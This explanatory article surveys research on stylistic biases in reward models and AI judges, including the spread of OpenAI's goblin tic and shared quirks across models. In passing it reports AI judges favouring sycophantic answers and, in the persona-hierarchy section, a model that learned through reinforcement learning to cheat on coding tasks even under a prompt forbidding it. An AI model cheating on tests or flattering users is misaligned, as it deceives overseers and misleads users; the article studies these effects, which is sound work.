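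Repeated rounds amplify a habit only while it keeps earning a higher reward. If raters tire of the word and start rejecting it 52.4 percent of the time, a reward model trained on their new choices will reverse the sign of δ, and each round will divide the odds by 2.6. Five more rounds would then bring the word from 55 percent of answers back to 1 percent.

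## Which stylistic features do reward models and AI judges favour?

Most of the reward models and AI judges that researchers have tested favour elaborately formatted answers, and people often do too. Many also choose vague or jargon-filled answers more often than people would, and several favour "not X but Y" even where nothing in the conversation calls for it. They differ more on length. Some older reward models favour long answers, while some newer ones penalise length so heavily that they score a wrong answer above a longer, correct one.

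### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can test whether a reward model favours a feature by using it to score two versions of a response that differ only in that feature, as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did with bold type and lists. Any difference between the scores should then come from the feature.

Comparing the average scores of ordinary answers with and without the feature would be easier, but it can mislead, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE*. If the gloomy answers in a collection also contain more typos, a reward model that penalises typos will give them a lower average score even if it ignores tone. Editing the text can separate tone from typos, but researchers usually use a language model to do the editing, and it also makes unrequested changes.

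Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then told GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered the score by two points.

Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o edited the new version so that it started with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten texts gives an effect of zero, which is correct, because neither text contains typos. The estimate for any feature is the average over many answers of

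$$r(x, y_{\text{with}}) - r(x, y_{\text{without}})$$

where x is the prompt and both versions of the answer have gone through the rewriting model.

Rewriting twice works if the model makes the same unintended changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score independently of the feature. Typo corrections meet both conditions. But a model that lengthens an answer may also make it more informative, and rewriting twice won't remove that difference. The method found a much smaller effect of length on several leading reward models than a comparison of averages suggested. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent length bias may have come from how people measured it.

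### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied the method to length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite the answers to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrite those versions to remove it. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they used questions that expressed the user's opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language research, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

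Four reward models scored each pair. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged the pairs, and three people voted on each. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs overall, but on only 12.6 percent of the pairs that tested structure. They chose the more structured answer 89.5 percent of the time, about as often as people did.

The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1 percent of pairs, compared with 33.7 percent for people. They chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5 percent of pairs, compared with 20.9 percent for people, so people disliked jargon while the reward models showed almost no preference either way. If reward models and people had chosen independently at those rates, they would have disagreed on 49 percent of the jargon pairs. They actually disagreed on more than half, so the reward models' scores on these pairs did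 not help predict which answer people would prefer.

The AI judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. The reward models chose it less often than people did. A developer who replaces a reward model with an AI judge may therefore exchange the reward model's bias for a bias towards sycophancy.

Some of the disagreement is noise in the human votes. Judging from the published agreement figures, all three people voted the same way on only about 16 percent of the length pairs that had a majority. Random votes between two options would all match 25 percent of the time, though raters could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. People apparently had no firm shared opinion about many of these pairs.

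Votes on vagueness were more consistent, but three of the researchers cast them, and the pairs may not isolate vagueness. In the paper's printed example, the vague answer is a string of points with labels such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", while the specific answer is ordinary prose. The reward models may therefore favour vague answers partly because they favour structure. If GPT-4o adds such labels only when it makes an answer vaguer, rewriting twice doesn't separate the two effects.

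### The training data and a possible repair

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, published by the Chinese company Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 answer pairs from the dataset, when only one answer was structured, it was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. People who chose the answers with jargon may not have liked the jargon itself, since in ordinary data it often comes from a writer who knows the subject.

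Across the edited pairs for all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn slight imbalances in the training data into stronger preferences. They didn't test this directly by training reward models from scratch on balanced data.

The researchers tried to fix this by training the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. To make the examples, they took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The reward models' disagreement with people then fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Disagreement fell by three points for length and rose by about four or five for sycophancy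 and structure, but these three changes could all be due to chance.

In the new pairs, the worse answer always has the feature, so a reward model can learn to penalise it everywhere, including in answers that need it. A pharmacist asking about a drug interaction, for example, may want the technical terms. For structure, the reward models already chose the edited version about as often as people did, and training on the new pairs made them choose it less often than people.

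### When is "not X but Y" called for?

A good evaluator would reward "not X but Y" where it corrects a real misunderstanding and mark it down where it corrects nothing. *Not X, but When*, the October 2026 study of the Mandarin equivalent, *bushi X, ershi Y*, tests whether evaluators can tell the difference. It first sorts uses of the construction with a series of questions. A use is defective if, for example, it rejects something true or attributes a view to someone who doesn't hold it. Any other use is "substantive" if X and Y form a real contrast, the context gives a reason to consider X, and rejecting X tells the reader something new. If it fails any of these conditions, it is "optional", meaning correct but unneeded.

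The sentence "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" says that reading and writing files, not the processor, is slowing a computer down. The words "not the CPU" are substantive if the user has just reported that a faster processor didn't help. They serve no purpose if nobody has mentioned the processor, and they are redundant if the answer has already ruled it out.

The researchers gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models and counted the construction in their answers.

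| Writer | Uses per 10,000 Chinese characters | Times the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.68 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 6.75 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.59 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.41 | 3.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2.38 | 2.5 |
| People | 0.94 | 1 |

The human rate is only approximate because it is based on 38 uses in a mixture of student essays, exam answers, forum posts and role-played dialogue, none of it written in response to the prompts the models answered. The search of the human texts also counted some forms that the search of the models' answers missed, so in this respect the table understates the gap.

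Of the models' 307 uses of the construction, 141 were substantive, 162 (52.8 percent) were optional and four were defective. Among the optional uses, 74 rejected something that the context gave no reason to consider, and 86 were redundant because they repeated a point that was already settled. The redundant uses tended to come late, typically 86 percent of the way through an answer, while the substantive ones came about a third of the way through. A third of the redundant uses followed a phrase that signals a summary, where the construction is often a closing flourish.

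People also used the construction unnecessarily, in 11 of 33 cases. If 52.8 percent of each model's uses are unneeded, matching the overall share, the models produce four to 15 times as many unneeded corrections per character as people do, though the human figure rests on only 11 cases.

The labels involve judgement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the models' uses and the researchers audited its labels, while OpenAI's Codex labelled the human uses without the same review. Two people with a background in linguistics independently labelled 100 uses and agreed in 77 cases on whether the use was substantive, optional or defective.

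### How evaluators score the construction

The researchers then compared each original answer with two edited versions, one that reversed the order ("Y, not X") and one that kept only Y. When the correction was unnecessary, the reward models FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias scored the original above the reversed version in 68 to 77 percent of untied pairs. ArmoRM favoured the original only weakly, and InternLM2 favoured the reversed version.

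To check whether the originals were simply better written, the researchers had another model rate every version on 24 aspects of quality and kept only the pairs with equal ratings. The table covers both needed and unneeded uses and again leaves out ties.

| Reward model | Original beat "Y, not X" | Original beat Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 78% | 68% |
| Skywork | 73% | 69% |
| OffsetBias | 73% | 53% |
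| ArmoRM | 55% | 69% |
| InternLM2 | 36% | 54% |

The result depends as much on the comparison as on the reward model. ArmoRM showed little preference about the order but usually scored an answer lower when the rejected alternative was deleted. OffsetBias favoured one order but showed almost no preference between answers with and without the alternative. The samples are also small, and InternLM2's 36 percent, from 16 wins and 28 losses, could be chance.

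These tests compare an original text with an edited one, the design that *RATE* warns about. If the editing made sentences slightly awkward, the original would win more often regardless of which construction it contained. Matching the texts on quality reduces this problem but may miss small differences in fluency.

The problem doesn't affect the study's most important result, which is that the judges' preference for the original hardly differed between needed and unneeded uses. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared the same versions on a scale where 1 means a strong preference for the original, 0.5 a tie and 0 a strong preference for the edit. Against the version with Y alone, Claude's average was 0.632 for substantive uses, 0.630 for uses without a reason in the context and 0.638 for redundant ones. GPT's preference for the original was much weaker, at 0.519 for uses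 without a reason, and it also hardly varied with need. Clumsy editing could raise all of these scores, but it wouldn't make them equal. If the judges' preferences depended on whether a correction was needed, they should have favoured the original more strongly when the edit deleted a useful one.

Claude had also supplied the original labels, so it could often recognise an unneeded correction when asked directly. As a judge, it didn't count the correction against the answer, although its instructions mentioned relevance and concision. One answer said that Messi's World Cup title was "not because he finally won" but because he had given more than twenty years for this redemption, though nobody had suggested the first explanation. The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately".

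The reward models were nearly as insensitive. On average, they favoured the original over Y alone more strongly when the correction was needed, but only by about 0.015 standard deviations of the scores.

### Where the Mandarin habit grows

The construction became more common at all seven training steps that the researchers could examine in open models, five from a base model to SFT and two from SFT to DPO. DPO added more than SFT in both Tülu 3 (0.15 uses per 10,000 characters versus 0.02) and OLMo 2 (0.12 versus 0.08). By contrast, much of the general assistant style in English was already there after SFT.

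These increases start from almost nothing. Most of the open versions stayed below about half the human rate, so their training can't explain why commercial models use the construction so heavily. OLMo 2's rise at SFT also becomes a fall if the count excludes answers that hit the length limit.

In the preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, chosen answers contained the construction more often than rejected ones, by 15 and 27 percent respectively. These differences are weak evidence of a direct cause because the counts are tiny. In Tülu 3's data, 86 chosen answers and 75 rejected ones contained it, out of 271,958 pairs, and in OLMo 2's the counts were 253 and 200 out of 376,910. The two datasets also share most of their prompts, so they are hardly independent.

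The gap disappears when the researchers adjust for answer length and the proportion of Chinese in the answers. Longer answers have more room for any construction. English pairs, which make up most of the data, might also have taught the models a habit that carried over into Chinese, but the researchers didn't count the English construction. As a direct test, they propose training copies of one SFT model on preference data that differs only in matched edits of the construction.

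### When reward models penalise length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that four recent reward models favour shorter answers on school mathematics problems, the opposite of what we would expect if they had learned a preference for long answers from raters. For each problem, the researchers had a Llama model write a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. The same model then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

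| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older DeBERTa model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they were about equally long, and usually picked the longer one when they weren't. The newer models could distinguish them, but often picked the incorrect solution once the correct one was padded. A reader might well prefer a correct solution without padding, but padding doesn't justify choosing an incorrect one. Fein and colleagues infer that the penalty for padding comes from training data that the newer models' developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers, but they didn't test this by varying the curation.

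The researchers undid much of the penalty for padding by finding the direction in each reward model's activations that separates padded from short solutions and removing it, as Anand and colleagues did with assistants' style. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0 to 81.4 percent. The padding might have introduced mistakes that better reward models would detect, but scattered mistakes wouldn't easily explain this recovery.

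On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with many kinds of prompts, however, the same newer models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47. Longer answers to varied questions may often be better, so these results don't contradict the mathematics test. But a developer who saw only the correlations might add a length penalty to a reward model that already penalises padding too heavily.

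### Shared biases and individual quirks

A general taste for elaborate style is the best candidate for a shared bias. The benchmark RM-Bench pairs right and wrong answers written in different styles. In its Easy pairs the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard pairs the wrong one does. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested three reward models of very different sizes:

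| Reward model | Parameters | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 2 billion | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX | 7 billion | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| INF | 70 billion | 92.8% | 52.4% |

Each fell by about 40 points, and two ended up below 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. INF's size evidently didn't prevent the drop. But the bias can be much weaker. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists results for Skywork's second series of reward models, which share a training method but start from different base models. The smallest fell from 90.3 to 54.8 percent, while one built on Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 97.0 to 86.5.

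Reward models differ more in how they respond to individual features. Shinoda and colleagues also tested accuracy on ordinary benchmark pairs. FsfairX's accuracy fell from 95 percent when the better answer was longer to 78 percent when it was shorter, while GRM and INF each dropped by about one point. All three judged the same pairs, so harder questions can't explain why only FsfairX did badly. FsfairX also lost 20 points when the better answer had fewer exclamation marks, compared with nine for GRM and seven for INF.

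*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* averages its results for jargon and vagueness over four reward models trained on the same data, the Skywork collection, so the results may reflect that collection more than reward models in general. Several reward models, but not all, give higher scores to "not X but Y", and length can raise or lower scores.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses corrections separately for each reward model and dataset. The five reward models it tested agreed with voters in only 20 to 51 percent of the Arena votes where people's preferences conflicted with style. The corrections raised accuracy by 18 points on average. InternLM2, the model that favoured "Y, not X" in the Mandarin study, agreed with voters most often before correction.

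Other biases look like accidents of one model's training. Tests like *RATE* can miss these because they start from a feature that somebody already suspects. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a program that proposes and tests possible biases, keeping those that raise an answer's reward but make it worse according to an AI judge. It found that a leading Skywork reward model often gives higher scores to answers with redundant spaces between the words, which human taste doesn't obviously explain. Training an assistant against this reward model alone could give it a tic that no other company's assistant has.

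## How did a reward for one personality spread goblins through OpenAI's models?

A reward meant to make one of ChatGPT's optional personalities playful also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI found the link by comparing scores for answers to the same tasks. Few developers have published evidence that connects a tic so directly to a particular reward. The creatures also appeared in answers that this reward never scored. OpenAI has a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker, and a later experiment suggests that such a habit sometimes appears only with the prompt it was learned under.

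### Two-thirds of the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" 52 percent, which OpenAI didn't find especially alarming.

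The creatures became much more noticeable, especially to programmers, with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. One product manager told the Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT had called a flaw in his code a "classic little goblin", and he counted more than 20 unprompted mentions, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*.

OpenAI then looked at which users were getting the goblins. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, each set by a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. Under the "Nerdy" prompt, the model was to act as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

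OpenAI argues that an internet fashion would have spread more evenly. But the clustering could also arise because the prompt invites whimsy and because people who pick a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than other users. OpenAI used the clustering to decide where to look, and the growth from one release to the next gave it a reason to suspect training.

### Comparing answers to the same task

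OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets audited.

Each comparison is between answers to the same task, so a dataset full of questions about fantasy games can't create the effect by itself. The 76.2 percent is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how often a goblin answer scored higher than the others or by how much. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce this percentage is 21, with creature words scoring higher in 16. If the reward were unrelated to creature words, a result at least that high would occur by chance about once in 75 tries, and OpenAI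 was checking more than one reward signal. Chance is still a poor explanation, because the signal that stood out belonged to the personality already responsible for most of the goblins.

The audit didn't compare answers that were identical except for the goblins, so the reward may have favoured the general tone rather than the creature. An answer with a goblin in it probably contains other jokes too, and the reward was supposed to favour playful answers. This uncertainty hardly affects the explanation for the growth, since a habit can spread when a reward favours something that tends to accompany it. But it matters a good deal for the repair, because a reward for whimsy in general could promote some other whimsical word once the goblins are gone. OpenAI could have tested which one the reward favoured by deleting the creatures from the answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such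 test.

It is also unclear whose preference this was. The blogger andreea points out in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI never says whether the reward came from people's choices, an AI judge or some kind of style classifier. So although the goblins are good evidence about what a reward favoured, they are not evidence that any rater liked them.

### Answers that the reward never scored

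OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes goblins more likely under one prompt can make them more likely under others. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty doesn't predict this spread, because it treats each prompt separately.

To check for this, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. Suppose that 2 percent of Nerdy answers and 0.02 percent of other answers mention a goblin at the start. If both rates grow fivefold, they reach 10 percent and 0.1 percent, so a user without the Nerdy prompt still sees a goblin in only one of every thousand answers.

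OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from Nerdy training. The two rates rose together, which fits that conclusion, but they would also have risen together if some other part of training had encouraged mentions of creatures under every prompt. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

The figures for released models also don't fit easily with a proportional rise. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, using numbers from OpenAI's chart, reports that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881 percent from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, or about 40-fold. They rose by 737 percent under Quirky, 265 percent under Friendly and only 64 percent under the default personality, and fell under Efficient and Professional. Both sets of results can be true, since one follows a model through training and the other compares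 two finished models that differ in many ways. But if the default rate did keep pace with Nerdy during training, something else must have kept it low in the released model, and OpenAI doesn't say what.

### The loop through fine-tuning data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop to explain how the habit spreads from one model to the next, rather than just within one training run. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model learns to mention goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on these examples learns the habit by imitation. It therefore already mentions goblins more often when its own reinforcement learning begins, which gives a reward more of them to reinforce. The examples can also pass on the habit after developers have dropped the original reward.

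OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The examples with tics could have fed the loop, but how much they contributed is unknown, because OpenAI doesn't report how many there were or what share of the SFT data was written by models. It also doesn't report training a model with these examples removed and everything else unchanged.

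### The repair, and why GPT-5.5 missed it

OpenAI retired Nerdy on March 17, 2026, 12 days after GPT-5.4 Thinking came out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) said this was "to simplify options and improve response quality" and didn't mention goblins. Nerdy's users went to the default personality, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. If the 2.5 percent of responses that had been Nerdy took on the average rate of the others, total mentions would fall by about 66 percent with the model unchanged, so the drop doesn't show that the model had unlearned anything.

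The company also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It doesn't show whether the SFT examples caused the habit, because GPT-5.5's training may also have included the faulty reward.

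OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company added an instruction never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and that the public found it before OpenAI had explained it. OpenAI later published a command that lets programmers run Codex without the instruction, which implies that the tendency was still in the model.

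OpenAI appears to have published no goblin rates for any model trained after the repair. Its release notes for GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 describe fewer emojis and less formatting but don't mention creatures. An outside researcher quoted by Northeastern Global News (2026) expects developers to keep missing similar habits because they are under pressure to release models quickly.

### Before GPT-5.1

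OpenAI's report gives no base rates, so the 175 percent rise after GPT-5.1 could have started from a few mentions of goblins per million answers or a few per thousand. This was one of andreea's complaints, along with the lack of confidence intervals.

The first goblins may also predate the report's timeline, which OpenAI concedes, linking to a Reddit thread. Ace Linguist (2026), a blog about language, dates the goblins and gremlins in its author's chats to late March 2025, more than seven months before GPT-5.1. It suggests they came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins, as in "art goblin". OpenAI made a deal for Reddit's data in 2024 and reportedly made one for Tumblr's.

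If that is right, the model learned the metaphor in pretraining, and the Nerdy reward made it use the metaphor more often. It is still unclear why this reward favoured creatures over other kinds of playfulness. Under the Nerdy prompt, the model was supposed to enjoy the world's strangeness and undercut pretension. One guess is that a word like "goblin" lets it do both at once.

### Teaching small models to say "goblin"

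In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They had a small model answer thousands of ordinary questions and told it to mention a goblin every time. Asked for the time in Perth, it cited "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on these same answers, using a different system prompt for each copy.

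With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1 percent of answers under that prompt and 50.5 percent under others, while Qwen did so in 56.0 and 39.4 percent. With the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts.

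This may conflict less with what happened at OpenAI than it seems to, because Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in percentage points, while OpenAI reported relative increases. If an untrained model mentions goblins in 0.01 percent of its answers, a rise to 0.4 percent is a 40-fold increase, but 99.6 percent of answers still don't mention them.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between prompts to a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, which they think influences a model's answers under every prompt. In their account, training under a prompt that evokes something close to this persona changes behaviour everywhere, while training under a more distant prompt has a local effect. They measured distance by comparing the model's average activations with and without each prompt. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, habits learned under more distant prompts tended to spread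 less to other prompts, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

Earlier training also matters. In one experiment, the researchers first trained models to mention goblins without any system prompt, then trained them again to do so under a specific one. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins, averaged over three choices of that prompt.

| Training | Under the second-stage prompt | Under other prompts |
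|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68.0 percent was already there after the first stage, but the second stage added 21.6 points under prompts it never used. The same training on a fresh model left the rate under those prompts at 0.4 percent. OpenAI's models may similarly have already had a slight goblin habit under the default prompt, either the one behind the early sightings or one learned from recycled SFT answers. If so, the effect of a Nerdy reward would have spread more easily than in a fresh model.

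Distance from the default persona explains the goblins less well than it explains other habits. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to answer under the nerdy prompt as it would without it, which almost eliminated the distance. The gap for sycophancy then shrank from 26.0 to 5.6 points, but the gap for goblins shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3.

The goblin experiment also used SFT on small models, with a goblin in every example, while the habit in OpenAI's models grew from a reward. Two other tests show that rewarded behaviour can spread, though neither rewarded a style. In one, by Zhao and colleagues, a model learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tasks under one prompt, and it cheated about as often under a prompt that forbade cheating. In the other, from OpenAI, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026)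 found that rewards for beneficial traits improved behaviour outside the areas covered in training.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to contain the habit by adding a KL penalty while training under "You are a helpful assistant". It penalized any change in the answers the model gave without a system prompt. Llama's goblin rate fell from 50.5 to 6.1 percent under other prompts and rose slightly, to 64.0 percent, under the training prompt. A developer could use such a penalty without knowing which word to look for.

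## Why do models from different developers share tics?

Imitation is the cause with the best experimental support. Developers often train new models on the answers of existing ones, which passes on the existing models' style. Similar preferences among raters, reward models and AI judges probably contribute too, but their effect is harder to measure. A tic that many models share is poor evidence that one particular model learned from another.

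### Four possible causes and what they predict

Raters at different companies may like the same things. If so, preference training should promote the same tics at each company independently, and people should choose the version with the tic when two versions of a text differ only in that respect. Typicality bias, a preference for familiar text, would also push assistants toward the same style, provided that their base models assign high probability to the same text.

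Developers, especially those of open models, also share preference datasets and reward models. This sharing should spread accidental quirks as well as habits that raters like. For example, raters at several companies are unlikely to have independently come to prefer the name "Elias", which appears in preference data that was probably used to train current models.

AI judges could have a similar effect if they favour prose that resembles a model's. Assistants trained on their judgments should then move toward text that the judges rate highly, whether or not people like it.

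Finally, a developer may train a model on another model's outputs. Some do this deliberately, which is called *distillation*, and others may do it by accident when they collect web pages that people wrote with AI. If distillation explains the shared tics, the new model (the *student*) should resemble a particular older model (the *teacher*) in many small ways, and the resemblance should appear during SFT.

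None of these causes has to explain every tic, since some habits, such as the em dash, vary widely between developers.

### How similar are the answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests like those real users make, such as writing a motto or a product description. Each model answered each request 50 times. They converted every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The average was 0.81 for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, which both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases.

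A similarity of 0.82 is hard to interpret without a comparison, and it isn't the percentage of words that two answers share. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but answers to the same request, such as two descriptions of phone cases, will have a lot in common whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) used a stricter comparison, pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range between models. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it, because the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

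Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time formed two visible groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5 percent mentioned a river but only 13.6 percent mentioned a weaver, fewer than mentioned a sculptor or a pickpocket. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 subjects the critics tried. The concentration on rivers is still striking, but neither study asked people for metaphors, and people might think of a river first too.

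The original study also tested how well reward models and AI judges match human preferences. It collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human votes on each of 500 pairs of answers. The reward models' and judges' scores matched the average human judgement less closely when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher than the rest, training can make an assistant repeat that answer.

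Part of this result is a statistical effect, though. If people rate a group of answers almost equally, there is little variation to predict, so even a good reward model's scores will correlate less with their ratings. The test also compared the evaluators with people, not with each other. Assistants from different companies would converge only if their reward models favoured the same answer out of several good ones.

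### Alike, yet easy to tell apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. It identified the source of new answers 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They then trained classifiers on altered answers to find out which features distinguished the models.

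| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased answers | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

A classifier can identify which model wrote most answers from word choice alone. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But translating the answers replaces every word and barely lowers the classifier's accuracy, so the models must also differ in what they include.

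The five models can share a style and still be told apart this accurately because the classifier is trained only on the models' writing and learns only how they differ from one another. If all five used "testament to" thirty times as often as people do, the phrase would be a conspicuous tic but would not help the classifier. Many slight differences are enough to identify a model, even though a reader might notice none of them. If each clue in a text points to the right one of two models only 55 percent of the time, a majority vote among 100 independent clues would be right about 84 percent of the time, and a vote among 400 would be right about 98 percent of the time.

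Post-training may even make models easier to tell apart. Accuracy at distinguishing four open model families was 87.3 percent with the base versions and 96.3 percent with the post-trained ones. The comparison is rough because the base models received different prompts and used little formatting. But it fits the finding that post-training makes each model's writing less varied, since consistent writing is easier to recognise. Post-training can move all the models away from human writing in a similar direction and still give each one its own habits.

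### Do reward models favour one model's style?

Fein and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in the five reward models that they had tested for length. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models and calculated how probable each answer was according to ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. If $s_m(y \mid x)$ is the average log-probability per byte that model m gives to answer y, then the answer's closeness to that model's style is

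$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

Subtracting the median of the other nine models matters because some text is easy for every model to predict. If an answer gets −0.50 from Qwen2.5 7B and the median for the others is −0.58, the difference of 0.08 means that it is unusually natural for Qwen2.5. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between this difference and the reward. These are the results for four of the ten styles:

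| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 |

All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was natural for Qwen2.5 7B, but their scores followed no shared pattern for Llama 2 and Gemma 2. They didn't simply score text higher when it resembled the output of the models they were built on, since Skywork-Qwen-8B, which started from Qwen3 8B, had a correlation of only 0.06 with that model's style. Most of the effects are small, and even the largest correlation, 0.37, accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in reward ranks.

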